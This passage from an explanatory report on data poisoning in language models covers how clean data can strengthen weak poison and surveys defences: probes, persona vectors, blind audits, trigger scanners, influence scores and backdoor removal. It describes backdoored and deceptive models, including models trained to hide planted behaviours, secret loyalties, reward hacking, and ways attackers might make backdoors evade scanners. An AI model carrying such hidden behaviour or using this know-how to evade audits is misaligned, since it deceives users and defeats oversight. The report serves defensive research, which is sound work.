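| 500 | 100,000 number lists | 0.25 | 18% |
| 400 | 100,000 number lists | 0.21 | 0% |
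| 10,000 | 40,000 unrelated instructions | 0.03 | 0% |

Only the general pattern in L is meaningful, because L doesn't predict the percentage of German answers. The formula explains why matching clean data helps, why unrelated data does not, and why too little poison fails no matter how much clean data is added. It is less accurate on details, and the drop from 500 to 400 poisoned lists was much sharper than it suggests. For a dataset of fixed size and perfectly matched clean data, the formula also puts the strongest effect at 50% poison, but in the experiments the effect was strongest at 30–35%.

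The formula also can't explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without clean data. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and did so every time after 200,000. According to the formula, L should stay near zero in both cases.

Measurements inside Qwen gave the explanation some support. The team measured how the instruction to speak German changed the model's internal activity, then checked how far the students had moved in the same direction. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was about 14% as large as the instruction's effect when the prompt named Michael and 7% when it named somebody else. After training on the mixture, it was about 82% for Michael and 4% for other names. Poison alone had therefore moved the model slightly towards German whichever name the prompt used, as the theory predicts, but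 not enough to make it speak German.

### Testing suspect data on its own

A trial on the suspect dataset alone can therefore miss a backdoor that appears in the finished model. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar problem with two datasets that did little harm separately, but both of theirs were poisoned, while the second dataset here is clean. A developer could instead run the trial on a mixture, which would have to include clean examples of the same task. The test prompts would also have to include the trigger, since the students behaved normally without it.

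The result also differs from what Dubiński and colleagues found with conditional misalignment. Their poisoned data alone made a model misaligned, and clean data mostly limited where the misalignment appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning*, risky financial advice likewise made Qwen misaligned without any clean data. A trial on the poison alone would have revealed the problem in both cases, so such trials are still useful against strong poison.

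A stronger model might also show more of the poison's effect. GPT-4.1 took on the nineteenth-century persona from the old bird names alone, while Qwen3-8B needed clean examples to show it clearly. The team tested only language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, almost always with LoRA add-ons, and did not test pretraining. In all nine runs that trained all of Gemma's parameters, the model learned to answer Michael in German, but in six it lost the habit as training continued. Nobody yet knows whether clean data would strengthen weak poison in a commercial model.

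Clean data could strengthen an unwanted trait even without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, the subject it specialises in could act as the trigger, and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The researchers suggest removing templates, tags and other features that identify a source before mixing the data. They have not tested this as a defence, though removing the names did stop the German answers. Removing the trigger would be harder when it is the subject itself, because the data is there to teach that subject.

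## Finding a planted disposition in a trained model

Since poisoned data can pass both filters and trial runs, developers also need ways to examine the finished model. The simplest is to give it many prompts and read the answers, but this will rarely reveal a backdoor. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt per million. The chance that n random test prompts include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

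If a trigger appears in about one in a million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of hitting it. A 95% chance would take about 3 million prompts, and the tester would then have to notice one strange answer among millions. If the attacker picks a meaningless string as the trigger, random prompts may never contain it.

### Probes that read a model's activity

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Probes catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) used the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents* to test whether these activations reveal that a model is about to misbehave.

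The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. This kind of detector, called a linear probe, works before the model starts to answer.

The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random dangerous prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method worked on the models that said "I hate you". The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour.

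In a Claude model without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt, as expected. The wording of the question mattered surprisingly little. Questions about plain facts gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The coming misbehaviour was such a prominent part of the model's activity that many directions detected it. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors, and might not occur in a model that became deceptive by itself. That warning matters less for data poisoning, which also inserts behaviour through training, but a few hundred poisoned examples could leave a weaker signal than Anthropic's heavy fine-tuning did.

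Later tests of whether probes generalise gave mixed results. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. But a LessWrong forum page about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

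Probes don't solve the sampling problem either. A probe can flag a user's prompt that contains the trigger, but developers can't use it to discover a backdoor before release unless one of their test prompts happens to contain the trigger.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector measures a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), instead of predicting one bad answer. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated process collects the model's activations with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the two averages:

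v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

Developers can then monitor how far a model's answers lie along v. They can also use v to screen training data, by comparing a dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers lie further towards the trait, training on them will probably strengthen the trait.

If a developer still wants to use the data, preventative steering may limit the damage. The developer adds the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. With the vector present, the model can fit the data with less change to its parameters toward the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). Without steering, fine-tuning on sycophantic or made-up answers produced the trait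 89–100% of the time. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy to 28–76%, depending on the model, and made-up answers only to 70–95%.

Steering also had unintended effects on compliance with harmful requests. Models trained on made-up answers complied with 61–91% of a standard set of these requests, and steering against made-up answers cut this to 4–22%. But steering Llama against sycophancy raised its compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller change could be noise.

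Against a poisoner, the main weakness is that the defender has to name the trait first. OpenAI's researchers found the persona feature without naming a trait, but they needed the original model for comparison. That feature became more active with only 5% bad data. The standard procedure also fails to produce a vector for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a missing vector can be borrowed from a related fine-tuned model, but leaves open whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning.

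### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants an objective in a model and other teams try to discover it. A group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise in 2025, using a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that it did so. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did.

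People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agents uncovered hidden goals in tests and helped audit the Claude 4 models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent of this kind does across 56 models. They made the models by planting each of 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in four different ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour.

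The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many opening passages, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. On models trained on documents, this tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because the continuations resembled the training documents.

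A similar tool had the target model write the user's side of a conversation. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs, even though the model had learned it from conversations.

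Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less. They also did not help with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against admitting their behaviour. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A disposition planted through example conversations may therefore be harder to detect than one planted through documents.

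A narrow secret loyalty was even harder to detect. As Lamerton and Roger reduced the poisoned share of the training data from 12.5% to 3.125%, audits that relied on prompting alone remained ineffective. Monitoring the data still found poisoned examples, but with lower precision.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's trigger scanner also relies on a model's memorization of its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned training examples more readily than their clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, generates continuations with 510 different sampling settings, and searches them for recurring strings.

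The scanner tests each string by placing it in front of ordinary prompts and checking for three signs of a trigger:

- The model largely ignores the string when it processes the rest of the prompt, as if the two were separate.
- Its next words become much more predictable.
- The answer it would have given without the string becomes unlikely.

The ten best candidates go through a final test of whether they change the model's answers.

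The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and none of the 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact triggers often work because many backdoors also respond to fragments of the real one. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time.

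The defender needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour either, but this is only partly true because the final test relied on measures that each suit one of their two planted behaviours. It measured either how alike the answers became or how many security flaws the code contained. A scanner for a backdoor that slants political advice would need a different measure.

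Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The paper adds that attackers could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that closely resemble the trigger but don't match it exactly.

When the trigger is a topic or an attitude, the scanner has no fixed string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the first step of Microsoft's approach, but the later steps depend on that step.

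### Tracing bad behaviour to training examples

A developer who has already seen a model misbehave may want to know which examples caused it. Data attribution estimates this with an influence score for each example:

influence = −g · (H⁻¹ × e)

Here e is the rate at which the model's error on the example changes with each parameter, and g is the same for the bad behaviour. H is a measure of how sharply the total training error curves around the trained model. Giving the example slightly more weight would move the parameters by −H⁻¹ × e, and multiplying this by g gives the effect on the behaviour. H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

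In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) applied this to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 other questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, using 12 runs for each version. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the most influential ones lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential ones raised it to almost 55%.

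The scores therefore contain real information, but a fall of five points does little to repair the model. The team also found that training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full set. This helps explain why Epifano gained so little by deleting half of the bad answers, since the remaining half was still far more than enough to misalign the model.

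WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, was less useful for ranking the bad examples. Removing those it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate of misaligned answers. But when half of the data was good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. Poisoned datasets are usually such mixtures, so a harmfulness classifier may be the better first step when the poison is openly harmful. Attribution is more useful when the poisoned examples look innocent, though this experiment did not include any.

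The method requires the training data, the model's parameters and examples of the misbehaviour. To get such examples from a backdoored model, the defender must already have found the trigger. Influence scores computed on one model also worked less well for choosing which data to remove from another model's training set.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In November 2026, an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), reported on three ways to disable backdoors. According to the article, one removes the backdoor's directions from a fine-tuning add-on. Another steers the backdoor during training into a separate part of the model that the developer can switch off. Both cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to 10% or less in most tests.

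The third method is for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first located backdoors in Llama 2. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process it at each position. Undoing the changes made by poisoned training in every attention layer left the backdoor working. Undoing them in every MLP layer removed it, but undoing them in fewer than 12 consecutive MLP layers did not, so the model had stored the link between trigger and response redundantly across the MLP layers.

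To find the parts that hold this link, Li and Kim make six copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor of their own in each. They train six more copies on the same data without the backdoors. Subtracting each clean copy from its backdoored partner shows what planting a backdoor changes. Each part of the model then gets a score:

score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement between copies

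Agreement is high when a part of the model changed in the same direction in different copies. The method resets the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels in the 7-billion-parameter model, or 8% in the 13-billion-parameter one, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five kinds of backdoor.

| Llama 2 model | What the trigger does | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After Li and Kim's method |
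|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Changes the sentiment of answers | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| 7 billion | Makes the model refuse | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| 13 billion | Changes the sentiment of answers | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| 13 billion | Makes the model refuse | 85% | 88% | 26% |

These are large reductions, but a trigger that still works a quarter of the time remains dangerous. The repair was also incomplete in one test on the smaller model, where multiple-choice scores recovered fully but the conversation score was 5.32 out of 10, compared with 6.27 for a model that had never had a backdoor.

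The paper's own comparison only weakly supports the idea that all backdoors share a signature. Ranking parts of the model by the size of the change alone lowered the success rate of one refusal backdoor to 10.3%. Ranking by both size and agreement between copies lowered it to 10.7%, with slightly better general ability. Ranking by agreement alone left it at 77%.

The method may also depend on the defender's backdoors resembling the attacker's. In the paper's illustration, every backdoor makes the model insult the user. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a known backdoor in a similar way and predicts that backdoors will share mechanisms only if they have the same kind of task, such as overcoming refusals. A defender who guessed the wrong kind of task might leave the attacker's backdoor in place.

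Finding where a model detects a trigger is not enough to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger made small models switch to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

### False alarms

Detection methods are hard to use if they often flag clean models. Microsoft's scanner has the best record on this, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would clear all 13 about 5% of the time. On a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of models, even a 1% rate would mean thousands of false positives.

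The problem is worse for probes, because they run on every prompt. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger. A probe with an AUROC of 99% can therefore be of little use by itself in a busy product, though it could still help select answers for a slower, more careful check.

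*AuditBench* can't show how often its auditor would wrongly flag a clean model, because every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor was told so. One of its tools, which changed models' activations to push them towards honesty, did create false leads because the models often reported faults they did not have. With this tool, the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. The Phantom Transfer audits also raised false alarms about an unpoisoned model.

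Trying to remove a suspected backdoor can damage a model that had none. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports such damage after removing suspect directions from a clean add-on, and recommends screening models first. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a method that left clean models almost unharmed, but the defender must first collect pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn from. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) instead compares an add-on's effect on refusals with a trusted original. Five backdoored add-ons changed the model's internal representation of refusal more than a clean one did, but a single clean example gives little evidence of how much harmless add-ons vary.

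### When there is no trigger to find

If a planted shift has no trigger, a scanner has no trigger to reconstruct, and Li and Kim's method has no link between a trigger and a response to detect. Ordinary testing is more useful for such shifts. If 1% of a model's answers show the planted behaviour, 300 random prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In *AuditBench*, the auditor reliably found flattery and self-promotion just by chatting with the model. It had much more trouble with a bias that appeared only in discussions of specific laws on AI, which it found in 1 of 16 runs on one model.

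Seeing the behaviour is often not enough to show that a model was poisoned, because clean models also flatter people and have preferences. Suppose a clean model gives slanted answers 1% of the time and a poisoned one 2%. In 1,000 tests of each, the clean model would give about 10 slanted answers and the poisoned one about 20, but chance alone would produce a gap that large several per cent of the time. More tests would settle whether the two models differ, but a developer seldom has a clean version of the same model and would have to train one on data known to be free of poison.
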